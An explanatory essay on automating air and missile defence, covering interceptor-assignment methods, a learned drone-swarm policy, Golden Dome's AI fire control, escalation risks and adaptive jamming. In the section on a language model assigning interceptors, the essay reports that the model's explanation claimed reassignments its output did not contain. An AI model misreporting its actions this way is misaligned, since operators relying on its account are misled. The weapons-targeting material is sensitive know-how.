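The basic formula includes no cost for using interceptors. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost for each weapon used. If an interceptor costs 2.5 on the same scale as the threats, a second shot at the first threat is no longer worthwhile, because it prevents only 2.1 of expected damage. The defender fires one interceptor at each threat and keeps the third.

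This cost can differ from the purchase price. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, argue that American warships in the Red Sea "lost the exchange" because their interceptors cost a hundred times more than the Houthi drones they stopped. But the ships were protecting themselves and other vessels, which were worth far more than a drone, so each shot may still have been sensible. The price ratio matters if the attacker can keep sending drones until the defender runs out of interceptors. The cost of using an interceptor should then be based on what it could save in a later attack, which rises as the stock falls.

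In March 2026, Israel had to choose which Iranian missiles to shoot down. Iran had fired more than 400 missiles in the war that began in February, and the fighting of June 2025 had already reduced Israel's stock of Arrow interceptors, its main defence against long-range ballistic missiles. According to Newsmax's *Israel Shifts Missile Defense Strategy to Conserve Stocks* (2026), which draws on Reuters, officials decided case by case whether to engage a missile and with which system, and let some fall in open areas. They also used cheaper interceptors, with upgraded software, against missiles they would normally have left to Arrow.

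One evening two missiles got past David's Sling, the middle layer of Israel's missile defence, and hit the towns of Arad and Dimona. Hospitals admitted 31 people from Arad, including 18 children, and five from Dimona. The Israeli Air Force denied a systemic failure and pointed out that David's Sling had stopped the same family of missile before. A system that often succeeds can still miss. Judging whether using David's Sling instead of Arrow was the right choice that night would require each system's probability of stopping these missiles and an estimate of what the saved Arrow interceptors might stop later.

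Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* reports that the air defence force chooses which system to use under a policy set by the Air Force commander, taking into account stocks and available batteries. So people decide more here than they do with Iron Dome. They have time to do so because a ballistic missile from Iran flies for minutes, while a rocket from Gaza may fly for seconds.

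### Why large cases are hard

A computer can check every option in the small example immediately, but the number of options grows very fast with more interceptors and threats. If each interceptor can go to any of 10 threats or stay in its launcher, 10 interceptors allow 11^10, or about 26 billion, assignments. With 60 interceptors and 20 threats, the number of assignments has 80 digits.

Some large cases are still easy. If each threat gets exactly one interceptor and each pairing adds a fixed amount to the total, the Hungarian algorithm, from the 1950s, finds the best pairing in time that grows only with the cube of the number of interceptors. If all interceptors are equally good against any given threat, the defender can assign them one at a time, each to the threat where it prevents the most additional damage. In the example above, the first interceptor goes to the threat worth 10 (saving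 7), the second to the threat worth 4 (saving 2.8) and the third to the first threat again (saving 2.1).

That one-at-a-time method, maximum marginal return, can go badly wrong when interceptors differ. Suppose there are two threats worth 10 each. Interceptor A stops the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. Interceptor B, which is badly placed, stops the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. The method starts with the largest saving, so it sends A at the first threat. B then reduces the expected loss slightly more by firing at the second threat than at the first, which leaves an expected loss of 1 + 9 = 10. Sending A at the second threat and B at the first would have reduced it to 2 + 2 = 4.

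In the general problem, interceptors differ and a threat may need several of them. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case exactly without its running time growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Exact methods can rule out whole groups of assignments without checking each one, and they may solve a particular case quickly, but Mammadov and colleagues consider them impractical for large real problems. The defender also has to recalculate the assignments whenever a threat turns, an interceptor misses or a new salvo appears, so a good answer in half a second is usually more useful than the best answer in a minute.

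A large defence may also have no single computer with all the information. Mammadov and colleagues propose a method in which each launcher has data only on its own weapons and the targets it can detect. Each launcher bids for targets based on how much expected damage its weapon would prevent, and the launchers exchange bids until they agree. This removes the central computer as a single point of failure. The method is also designed to limit the number of messages, because radio signals can reveal a launcher's position.

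### A learned policy for drone swarms

Reinforcement learning is another way to approximate the best answer. A program receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and gets a score from a simulator. Training makes choices that led to better scores more likely. Over many simulated attacks, the program learns a policy, a rule that turns any situation into an action. Most of the computing happens during training, so the policy needs only a quick calculation in use, but the action it chooses is not guaranteed to be the best one.

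*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) tested this on a simulated attack by 50 explosive drones. The drones crossed a 200-by-200-metre area towards three protected zones, which were assigned values of 2, 5 and 10. Four fixed weapons defended the zones, and each had to turn towards a drone before firing and recharge for half a second afterwards. The drones differed in speed, size and explosive power, and the defence saw them imperfectly. For example, it correctly recognised a medium explosive charge only 40% of the time. It also did not know which zone a drone was aiming for.

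The policy chose a target for each weapon at every step. Its score started at zero, and when a drone hit a zone, the score fell by the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. Palmas compared the policy with random choice and with a hand-written rule that ranked drones by explosive power, closeness to the zones, and the zones' value and size. He ran 500 simulated attacks, 100 for each of five random starting points.

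| Average over 500 simulated attacks | Hand-written rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, as a share of the maximum possible | 52.14% | 40.70% |
| Time weapons spent locked on a target | 53.29% | 66.81% |
| Weapon utilisation | 54.99% | 63.29% |

The learned policy reduced the damage by 22%, but about two-fifths of the possible damage still occurred. The policy kept its weapons locked on targets for longer, which gave them more chances to fire. However, Palmas found only a weak link between tracking time and damage in individual runs.

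The policy beat a hand-written formula that leaves out a drone's speed and how far a weapon must turn to aim at it. Both matter a great deal when the fastest drones can reach a zone in a few seconds, so a better rule might close much of the gap. Palmas lists other common rules, including one based on a drone's distance from impact, but gives no results for them or for a conventional optimisation method. The zones, the weapons' positions and the number of drones were the same in every run, so the results do not show how the policy would perform at another site or against 200 drones. He has published the code, so others can test these points.

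Palmas intends the policy as decision support. It would rank the threats, and an operator would approve or change the ranking. That would be hard to do for each shot, because four weapons that each recharge in half a second could together fire several times a second. An operator could realistically approve the policy before an attack or switch it off during one, which amounts to a human on the loop.

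### A language model that assigns interceptors

Autenrieb and Ostermann, two engineers at the German Aerospace Center, gave the same kind of decision to a large language model, a system trained on text, in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025). They used GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Their program regularly sent the model a written description of the battle, including distances, closing speeds, the time until each target reached its goal, and the priority of each protected site. The model returned a list matching interceptors to targets. Ordinary software checked the list, prompted the model again if the list made no sense, and switched to a classical method after repeated errors. A standard guidance law then steered the interceptors.

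One reported scenario was two-dimensional, with ten interceptors already in the air, ten targets that did not manoeuvre and three protected sites. The interceptors stopped every target within 290 seconds, but classical methods did about as well.

This is weak evidence that the language model was good at assignment. The first assignment came from the Hungarian algorithm or a random start, and the prompt instructed the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. If the first assignment was good and the targets flew straight, a program that repeated its last answer might also have done well. A fairer test would start with a poor assignment, or have the targets change course, and count how often the model improved the assignment.

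Autenrieb and Ostermann also claim that the model makes decisions easier to interpret because it can add a short explanation. Their own sample exchange gives reason to doubt this. According to the explanation, the model reassigned interceptors 4 and 8, but the list it returned is identical to the previous assignment in the sample prompt. The exchange is only an illustration, but an operator who read only the explanation would have been misled.

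Each reply took one to two seconds, which is acceptable in a battle lasting almost five minutes but would use up much of the time available against a fast missile. A locally hosted model might be quicker and would not depend on an outside connection during an attack. A small 2024 model is also a poor guide to what later models can do. Proper comparisons with classical methods and other language models are planned.

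### What the simulations leave out

Every object in both simulations was hostile, so neither tested whether the computers could tell a drone from a bird or an enemy aircraft from a friendly one. Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after misidentifying them. Better assignment methods would not prevent that mistake, because they take the list of threats as given. If a friendly aircraft is on the list, they will assign weapons to it more efficiently.

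The attackers did not respond to the defence either. Palmas's drones followed preset paths, while a real opponent could watch how the weapons chose targets and send cheap drones to draw fire away from valuable ones. He leaves decoys, stealthy drones and coordinated groups for later work, along with trials involving real equipment and operators. Both studies also assumed the defence could keep every target in view.

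Decoys are a practical problem in Ukraine, where Russia sent hundreds of attack drones and decoys on many nights in 2025. In the formula, the chance that a target is a decoy lowers the value of stopping it. If an object is heading for a power station worth 10 but has a 60% chance of being an empty decoy, the expected value of stopping it is 4, and the defender should treat it like the second threat in the worked example. The 60% is difficult to estimate, especially at night and from a distance.

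Guided missiles are too scarce to use against every drone, so Ukrainian forces also rely on jamming, gun crews and small interceptor drones. A pilot typically steers an interceptor towards its target by video, and on some models image-recognition software takes over for the last stretch. The pilot still chooses the target, but may be unable to call off the attack if the video link is lost. Automatic gun turrets could leave less to the operator. In 2025 United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, promoted a turret called Sky Sentinel as needing little human input. That description leaves unclear whether a person must approve each burst of fire, and as a fundraiser, United24 has an interest in making the turret sound capable.

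### Tower 22, January 2024

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The first explanation was that American forces might have let the drone pass because they mistook it for an American one returning at the same time, the opposite of the mistake in the Patriot accidents. This explanation came from an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post, based on two unnamed officials.

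The Army's investigation later gave a different account. The Washington Post obtained a heavily redacted copy, and Stars and Stripes (2025) carried the Post's report. About 90 minutes before the attack, the night crew received a report that militias were discussing a drone strike in the area. At 5:30 a.m. they were watching the American drone finish its flight. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the friendly drone and kept their surveillance camera on it as it landed. Nobody assessed the object or told people to take cover before it exploded at 5:35.

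Crew members told investigators that they saw no drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. Their radars did not classify objects as drones. The crew were also exhausted from 12-hour shifts, and because an enlisted soldier was in charge instead of an officer, they were unsure of their authority to make important decisions. The militia may have timed the attack for the landing.

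Gopalaswamy and Dant treat the attack on Tower 22 as a failure to tell friend from enemy, and note that no interceptor was fired. The base had no interceptors, so even a perfect algorithm for assigning them to targets would not have helped. Its only defences against drones were electronic systems for disabling or diverting them. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the headquarters for the region, had turned down the base's requests for a system that could shoot drones down and for a radar that could detect them better.

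Automation could still have helped with the warning. An alarm that sounded for every unidentified object approaching the base might have given the soldiers up to four minutes to reach the bunkers. An automatic alarm can reasonably act on weaker evidence than an automatic weapon, because a false alarm sends people to shelter, while a mistaken shot may kill a friendly crew. But the evidence can't be too weak. If most unidentified objects were birds, soldiers would run to the bunkers several times a night and would soon start ignoring the alarm.

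Israel has tried to make such warnings more precise with a learning system. According to Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn*, the system uses about 60,000 recorded flight paths of missiles and drones to predict where an attack will land. It then recommends whom to alert and when to the Home Front Command, which is responsible for civil defence. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that a radar detection in Israel can trigger a warning with no human involved, so the two accounts differ on whether a person still has to accept the recommendation. Ynet also quotes Ran Kochav, a former air defence commander, as saying that the system "constantly learns and improves", but gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

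At Tower 22 the Army cut the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training. A rested crew is more likely to notice an unknown track, but it still needs a radar or camera that can tell a drone from a bird.

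## Golden Dome: the American plan for automated missile defence

Golden Dome is a planned American defence against missiles and drones that would join satellites, radars and interceptors through a common command system. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025. He wants it to protect the whole United States from weapons that may come from another continent, whereas Israel built Iron Dome to protect towns from short-range rockets.

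Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2026 that the United States' existing defences consisted of only a single layer of ground-based interceptors, designed to stop a small attack from North Korea (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). He said the country had no defence against advanced cruise missiles or against hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound.

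### A narrower first stage

General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would "deter a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation strike is a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off before they can order a response. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that this stage, which Guetlein calls Epic 1, would mostly use equipment the Pentagon already owns. Epic 2, due in 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

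The first stage is much narrower than Trump's order, which covered every kind of missile attack, including one by China or Russia. It also seems narrower than the 2028 version Guetlein described to senators in April, which he said would protect against "next-generation aerial threats", including drones and cruise, hypersonic and ballistic missiles. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* infers that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska, some Patriot and other Army batteries, and extra protection for Washington and the nuclear command. That is a trade newspaper's guess, since Guetlein has not published the design.

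Some of the work is under contract. In November 2026 Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said the programme had legally committed all of its funding, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Guetlein told the Senate that Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, 2026). La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that the Space Force has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, to develop interceptors that would orbit the Earth. The Space Force plans a demonstration in 2028. The Missile Defense Agency's SHIELD contract covers more than 2,400 companies and has a ceiling of $151 billion, but Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that it only gives those companies the right to compete for work,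 without specifying what the work will be or when it will come.

Most of the 2035 version is still a proposal. Guetlein estimates its cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully met Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says the higher estimate does not reflect what his office is building. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a one-off budget bill and only $398 million through the ordinary defence budget. Senators writing the defence budget objected that this endangered a long-term programme, and proposed adding $9.4 billion in ordinary funds. In August Guetlein had warned that work would stop without continued funding, according to Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns* (2026). The programme also faces technical delays, as the Next Generation Interceptor,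 which the Missile Defense Agency is developing for the ground-based system, will not have its first flight test until 2029, a year after the first stage is due.

### The command system

Guetlein's first priority is the software that would connect Golden Dome's parts. He calls it a "glue layer" because it would link the services' existing command systems without replacing them. In January 2026 he wanted it finished by that summer and interceptors connected to it in 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. Six companies were working on it in January and 11 by April.

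The link matters because American missile defences were mostly built to operate independently. A Patriot battery abroad, for example, may have to work without help. In the new arrangement, a satellite might detect a launch, a distant radar might refine the track, and the software might pick whichever launcher in the country was best placed to intercept the missile. Guetlein told the senators that AI would help make sense of the larger amount of data and produce "a better fire control solution".

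Guetlein also relies on this network to keep the cost down. Senator Angus King noted that defending Guam alone costs about $3.5 billion, so the original $175 billion estimate for Golden Dome would buy only 50 such defences. Guetlein replied that guarding one jewel takes a great deal of equipment, but a museum can protect all of its jewels by guarding the perimeter. This comparison holds only if the network works during an attack. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked about Chinese jamming, Guetlein said that some components could keep operating after losing their connection. Those components would again have only their own sensors to rely on.

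Holmes says the command system has passed several tests "with flying colors", but the programme has released almost no details. Defense Daily reports that Guetlein also described a test that hit its target exactly, but could not discuss the particulars. The secrecy is understandable, since an opponent could use the details, but it means outsiders do not know how many targets the tests included, whether there were decoys, or whether the crews knew when to expect an attack.

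### What AI would do

At an industry day in August 2025, Pentagon officials showed slides that mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". They did not explain what it would mean in practice, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). Other statements and requests from the Pentagon and its contractors give a better idea of what the AI is meant to do.

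One job is to combine data from many sensors. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, asked companies for software to merge radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into a single picture of missile and space threats. Military Times, which reported the request, does not connect it to Golden Dome, but the problem is much the same. The software must display its results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It should also give confidence scores with its alerts, which could go to an analyst for approval, to a person supervising an automatic system, or directly to other machines.

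Five seconds is fast for an intelligence report but not for missile defence, since the warhead of an intercontinental missile can travel about 35 km in that time. The unit also wants software that normally handles 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but can take bursts of up to five gigabytes, roughly three to four hours of ordinary traffic. An attack would probably cause such a burst, so a test at the normal rate would not show whether alerts would arrive in time during an attack.

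Another job is to tell warheads from decoys. This is hard in space because there is no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon and a heavy warhead released together follow almost the same path. Sensors have to detect smaller differences, such as how an object spins or cools. In *Pentagon Says Golden Dome -- "Generational Investment" -- Takes Flight*, the commentator Osborn expects AI to tell them apart by comparing sensor readings with a large database, but he was not describing an official design.

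Even imperfect sorting would save many interceptors. Suppose a missile attack releases 10 warheads and 90 decoys, and the software recognises 90% of the warheads but mistakes 20% of the decoys for warheads. The defender would fire at

9 warheads + 18 decoys = 27 objects

instead of 100, although one warhead would get through without anyone shooting at it. The difficulty is in knowing those percentages. The United States can train software on its own test decoys and on whatever foreign tests it has observed, but China or Russia could save its best decoys for a war. The software would then meet them for the first time during the attack, with no opportunity for its makers to correct it.

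The software would also recommend which interceptor to use against each target, a larger version of the assignment problem that Iron Dome's successors face. Interceptors in orbit make this problem harder. Gopalaswamy and Dant explain that an orbiting interceptor can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit brings it close enough. The set of available interceptors therefore changes from minute to minute, and each one can be used only once.

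### Smaller crews

Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programmes, wanted AI to reduce the number of soldiers Golden Dome would need. A launcher typically has a crew of two or three. He told Defense News in March 2025 that the Army might instead put missiles in containers or in the ground, test them remotely, and send someone to check them every couple of weeks.

Under his plan for the control stations, the Army would first define what each operator does at each terminal, then identify the data that lead the operator to act. It would then write a "decision rubric", a set of rules for turning the data into a decision. Finally, programmers would write AI software to apply the rubric. At certain "trigger points", the software would have to detect that it lacked the authority to decide and return the decision to a person. The Army intended to start with its defences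 on Guam and to shift its test campaign towards AI and autonomy after 2026.

This approach is more careful than the one behind Patriot, whose designers, according to Hawley's team, automated every function they could and left the rest to people. But a list of functions can miss some of what operators do. A good operator may notice that a track looks odd, or remember that a friendly aircraft is due back, even if neither is a written task. If the Army leaves such habits out of the rubric, the software will not do these things, and there will be fewer people to make up for it.

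The trigger points have a similar weakness. Software can pass a decision to a human when it calculates that a case is doubtful, but it may assign high confidence to some of its worst errors. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 met the computer's criteria for a missile, so a trigger based on uncertainty might not have saved it. A trigger based on consequences would be more dependable. For example, the software could require human approval for any shot near an air route, whatever its confidence in the target.

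Dan Wald, director of artificial intelligence at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, has suggested cutting the number of people needed for fire control "from a dozen to, you know, two men in a can". He was speaking at a symposium outside the official industry day, and the idea was a contractor's suggestion, not a Pentagon requirement. He described the change as moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", but also said the software would give recommendations. If it only recommends shots, the two people would still be in the loop, so it is unclear from his remarks whether the software could fire without their approval.

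If a crew of twelve had divided the tracks equally, cutting it to two would give each remaining person six times as many. The two could manage this by checking only a few of the recommendations, though experiments would be needed to find out how many one person can check properly. Both would also be looking at a picture produced by the same software, so the second person would add less protection than someone with a separate source of information, such as a phone line to air traffic control.

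### Why people could not approve every shot

Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time a hypersonic attack would allow. That number is plausible, since Guetlein told senators that China's weapon stocks range from several hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the type. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, called the size of salvos a very tough problem.

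A rough calculation shows how little time the orbiting interceptors might leave. Suppose a missile's engine burns for 180 seconds. Satellites need 45 seconds to observe enough of the flight, the software takes 5 seconds to process the data, and the interceptor needs 110 seconds to reach the missile:

180 − 45 − 5 − 110 = 20 seconds

A well-prepared officer could perhaps approve one shot within 20 seconds. If an opponent launched 200 missiles at once, the officer would have only a tenth of a second for each in those 20 seconds.

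The argument is weaker for the first stage. A single missile from North Korea would take about half an hour to reach the American mainland, and the interceptors in Alaska would engage it mid-flight, so a crew would probably have minutes to consider the shot. A decapitation strike from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner, but it might still involve only a few missiles. Most of the attacks that would make it impossible to approve each shot are ones that the Pentagon has put off defending against until 2035.

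Even in a large attack, an officer could still make one decision to engage a whole salvo and leave the individual targets to the computer, as the captain of an Aegis ship can. The officer would have little time, but judging whether an attack is under way is easier in 20 seconds than checking 200 tracks. Major General Mark Piper, the deputy director of operations at the American and Canadian air defence command, wants to go further. According to La Nación, he has called for an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds. No person can decide that fast, so someone would have to give permission beforehand.

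### Automation that rises with the threat

Guetlein described a compromise at an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026. He said control of the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and automation can increase as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who quote him, compare this to a slider and ask who moves it.

The base-rate problem that Patriot crews faced is a good reason to have such a slider, because the same alarm deserves more trust in a war than in peacetime. Suppose engineers test a warning system on equal numbers of real missiles and harmless objects, and find that 90% of a certain kind of alert are real. Such an alert is nine times as likely to come from a missile as from something harmless. Its meaning in use depends on how common missiles are:

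| Share of tracked objects that are hostile | Chance that the "90%" alert is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% |

Having a person investigate the alert makes sense in peacetime, but during a mass attack the pause would usually waste time.

However, the evidence that an attack has begun must come from a source other than the software's own alerts. If the software estimates the threat by counting those alerts, a burst of false ones will raise the estimate and make each one look more credible. Patriot's computer had a related fault when it treated the Tornado's missing identification signal as evidence of a missile.

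An opponent could exploit a slider that the software moves by itself. False radar echoes, decoys or a network intrusion might push it towards automatic fire, and the defender might then waste interceptors on false targets. The opponent could also observe how the system reacted and use that knowledge in a later attack. Alternatively, it might try to keep the system from switching to automatic fire. If the threshold were ten simultaneous launches, for instance, an attacker might begin with nine missiles so that the defender had to approve each shot by hand.

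Letting a person set the slider avoids some of this, but that person has to act early. A decapitation strike, the threat the first stage is designed around, is by definition a surprise. It would probably arrive while the system was in its peacetime setting and still needed approval from the leaders the attack was about to kill. A commander worried about this might leave the automation on throughout a long period of tension. Patriot crews did much the same in Iraq, staying in automatic mode while the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

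The Pentagon has not said publicly who would hold this authority. It might be the president, the head of Northern Command (which defends American territory), or an officer at one of three planned operations centres. The Vanguard USA's *JTF-Gold adds defensive cyber to its Golden Dome mission* quotes Colonel Kevin Stonerook, deputy commander of the task force preparing the system for use, as saying in October 2026 that the centres' responsibilities were "still an active discussion". If officers are still deciding what each centre does, they probably have not settled who may move the slider.

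### Rules written in advance

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and want its rules written before anyone needs them, then rehearsed. They say that governments settled similar questions about nuclear weapons through doctrine and law, and want the same approach for interceptors in orbit. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where people wrote the rules for warnings in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches.

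A written rule could address several of the objections to the slider. It might allow automatic fire only if two kinds of sensor had independently detected a launch and the predicted path ended on American territory. A named commander would have to give permission, which would expire after an hour unless renewed. The rule would be harder to trigger with false data, because an opponent would have to deceive both kinds of sensor at once. Officials could also examine the rule when they review the system under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons.

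Rehearsing the rule would be harder than in Israel. A mistaken interceptor could destroy a satellite launch, so the rule would need stronger evidence than one for sirens. The United States also has no record of thousands of missile attacks on its own territory. It does have plenty of data from recent fighting in the Middle East. Collins said his agency analysed data from every weapon system daily and passed it back to the crews, who changed their tactics within a day of seeing the enemy change theirs. But those attacks mostly involved shorter-range weapons, and real launches by China or Russia might look different. Simulations can help fill the gap, but their accuracy depends on how well their designers understand the adversary.

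Frequent updates also make the rehearsals outdated. Collins said his agency had sent hundreds of updates to missile defence systems in two years. Each update may well be an improvement, but a crew that practised with last month's software may misjudge what this month's version will do.

Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that the published contracts cover interceptors, satellites and launches, but not the rule for connecting a sensor to a weapon, a model for rehearsing it or a test to prove it works. They work in the industry and want the government to hire a neutral company to integrate the system, so they have an interest in making this criticism. The 11 companies working on the command system may also be doing some of this work out of public view. Still, the government would have to set the rule for automatic fire even if a contractor wrote the software, because that is a decision about authority.

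### Escalation between machines

A defence that reacts quickly can also make a crisis worse. King asked at the April hearing why the threat of retaliation, which had deterred the Soviet Union for decades, would no longer be enough. Berkowitz replied that the United States now faced several nuclear-armed rivals with better missiles, and that stability should not depend on leaving Americans exposed. That debate is older than AI and applies to any large missile shield. Automation adds the possibility that machines on both sides will react to each other before their governments understand what is happening.

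Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) studied this possibility for RAND in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, partly with a wargame, in which people play commanders or governments and decide what to do as an imaginary crisis unfolds. The report's abstract concludes that decisions by machines can lead to inadvertent escalation, meaning that a conflict grows although neither side intended it. The reasons it gives include the machines' speed, the ways their decisions differ from human understanding, and armed forces' limited experience with them.

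Deterrence has traditionally required people to predict how other people will react. According to a Sasakawa Peace Foundation article that discusses the RAND game, autonomous systems mean that people must also deter machines, and machines must deter people and each other. For example, a government might move a ship closer to show resolve while holding its fire. An opposing admiral could recognise the restraint, but a program that measures only the ship's distance and speed would classify it as an approaching threat. RAND's summary recommends studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets, which would include accidents like those involving Patriot.

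The game is useful evidence that people can reach an unwanted escalation by this route, but it cannot establish how likely that is. Players know that nobody will die, and the organisers have to decide beforehand how the machines behave. If they assume that machines shoot quickly and misunderstand signals, those assumptions make some escalation almost inevitable. The game also does not separate speed from the other causes on RAND's list. To do that, researchers would have to give many groups the same crisis, change only how fast the machines act, and compare the results. Wong and colleagues called for wargames with more scenarios. Burgess Laird, who co-wrote the report, cautioned in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that exaggerated forecasts had too much influence on discussion of military AI.

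Others have reached similar conclusions by argument. Johnson, then at the Middlebury Institute, argued in 2020 that using AI in place of human judgment in strategic decisions would be fundamentally destabilising. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* surveys fears of "flash wars", in which fast autonomous weapons escalate a conflict by accident, and of planners relying on recommendations they cannot inspect. Designers should worry about these mechanisms, but the arguments do not establish how likely they are. Delay also has dangers, because a government that expects to lose its command centres in the first ten minutes of a war may feel pressure to strike early. A dependable defence could reduce that pressure.

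How far the argument applies to Golden Dome depends on what the system can do automatically. An interceptor that destroys a warhead over the Pacific kills nobody and gives the attacker no new reason to fight. An interceptor in orbit is more dangerous in a crisis because it has to reach a missile within minutes of launch, when the missile may still be over or near the country that fired it. If the software mistook a Chinese satellite launch for an attack, an American weapon would destroy a Chinese rocket close to China. A Chinese system for detecting attacks from space might then react, and officers on both sides would have to explain the mistake before their automated systems responded further.

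Guetlein also told the senators that Golden Dome would include "left-of-launch" measures, meaning actions taken before an enemy missile is launched. According to Defense One, the industry-day slides used the term for gathering and sharing intelligence, which a machine could do without much danger. Military officers also use it for disabling a missile on its launcher, for instance by a cyberattack. An automatic system with that power would be attacking another country because it predicted a launch, and if the prediction was wrong, it would have attacked when no launch was coming.

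## Electronic warfare systems that devise their own countermeasures

A jammer is well suited to learning by trial and error. It can send one signal, measure how the enemy radar reacts and send a different one a moment later, whereas a missile battery can fire each interceptor only once. Most military aircraft instead carry a library of known radars and the responses that specialists prepared for each.

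### The library method

In the older method, aircraft, ships or ground stations record an opponent's radar signal, and analysts work out what kind of radar sent it and where it is weak. Engineers design and test a response, and programmers put the signal and the response into a mission data file, which the crew load before take-off. In flight, a receiver checks each signal it detects against the file and looks up the response.

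If a signal is not in the file, the aircraft can only record it. After landing, the crew send the recording to an intelligence centre, which may take hours, days or months to produce a countermeasure, according to Breaking Defense's *New plug-and-play AI can protect pilots of non-stealth planes* (2025). The jamming crew in Robert Work's example were following this procedure when they flew home with an unknown waveform.

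A library of known radar signals worked well when radars rarely changed. An analogue radar's signal depended on its components, and an opponent needed years to develop a new radar. In a digital radar, a software change can alter the signal. If analysts need a month for each new signal and the radar's owners introduce one every week, the library will always be about four versions behind.

Owners can also keep some signals secret until a war. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, describes a case from F-35 patrols near Ukraine after the 2022 invasion. Colonel Craig Andrle, then commander of an American fighter wing, said that he and the intelligence staff knew they were looking at a Russian SA-20 air defence system, but the jet did not identify it. He thought it might have been using a wartime mode that nobody had seen before. The F-35 flagged the unknown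 signal, specialists updated the file, and NATO aircraft could then recognise the radar. The library can therefore be updated after a new signal appears, but the first crew to meet that signal has to work without an identification from the library.

### How a learning system would respond

To do this in flight, DARPA started the two programmes that Work had cited. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) dealt with radio communications. Its 2010 request to industry covered battlefield radios and the mobile phones that insurgents used to set off bombs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology to automatically jam enemy adaptive* (2010). Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) followed in July 2012.

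DARPA divides ARC's task into four steps. The system first separates the unknown radar signal from the hostile, friendly and neutral signals around it. Next, it works out what threat the radar poses. A radar guiding a missile is more urgent than one searching the sky, even if the system cannot identify either. The system then generates a countermeasure and transmits it. Finally, it listens for a change in the radar's behaviour that would suggest the countermeasure worked.

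In Defense News' *Pentagon looks to adaptive EW systems to thwart future adversaries* (2016), Josh Niedzwiecki of the arms company BAE Systems described how an adaptive electronic warfare system responds when an enemy jams an aircraft's radios. The system measures the jamming, compares it with past jamming and picks the defence most likely to work. If the radios then function properly, the system can use that result in later encounters.

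Learning by trial and error means sometimes trying a response that looks worse than the best known one. Suppose a known response works 60% of the time. A new one is equally likely to be a good design that works 90% of the time or a bad one that never works, so its chance of working on the first try is 45%. A system that expects ten encounters with the same radar should still try it. If the new response works, the design must be the good one, and if it fails, the system can go back to the old response. On average this gives

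0.45 + 9 × (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.6) = about 7.1 successes

in ten encounters, compared with 6 for the old response alone. But the crew on the first encounter have a 45% chance of protection instead of 60%, and the benefit goes to later flights. A commander might accept this when jamming a radio network, but would have more trouble justifying it to a crew with a missile behind them.

### Tests of BLADE and ARC

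BLADE flew in a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, at a government test site. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016), which reprints a company statement, says that engineers flew for several hours among test signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links. More than 25 government observers watched the system detect, characterise and jam communications that adapted to it. Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes, told Defense News that his team had given the system no information about those communications beforehand.

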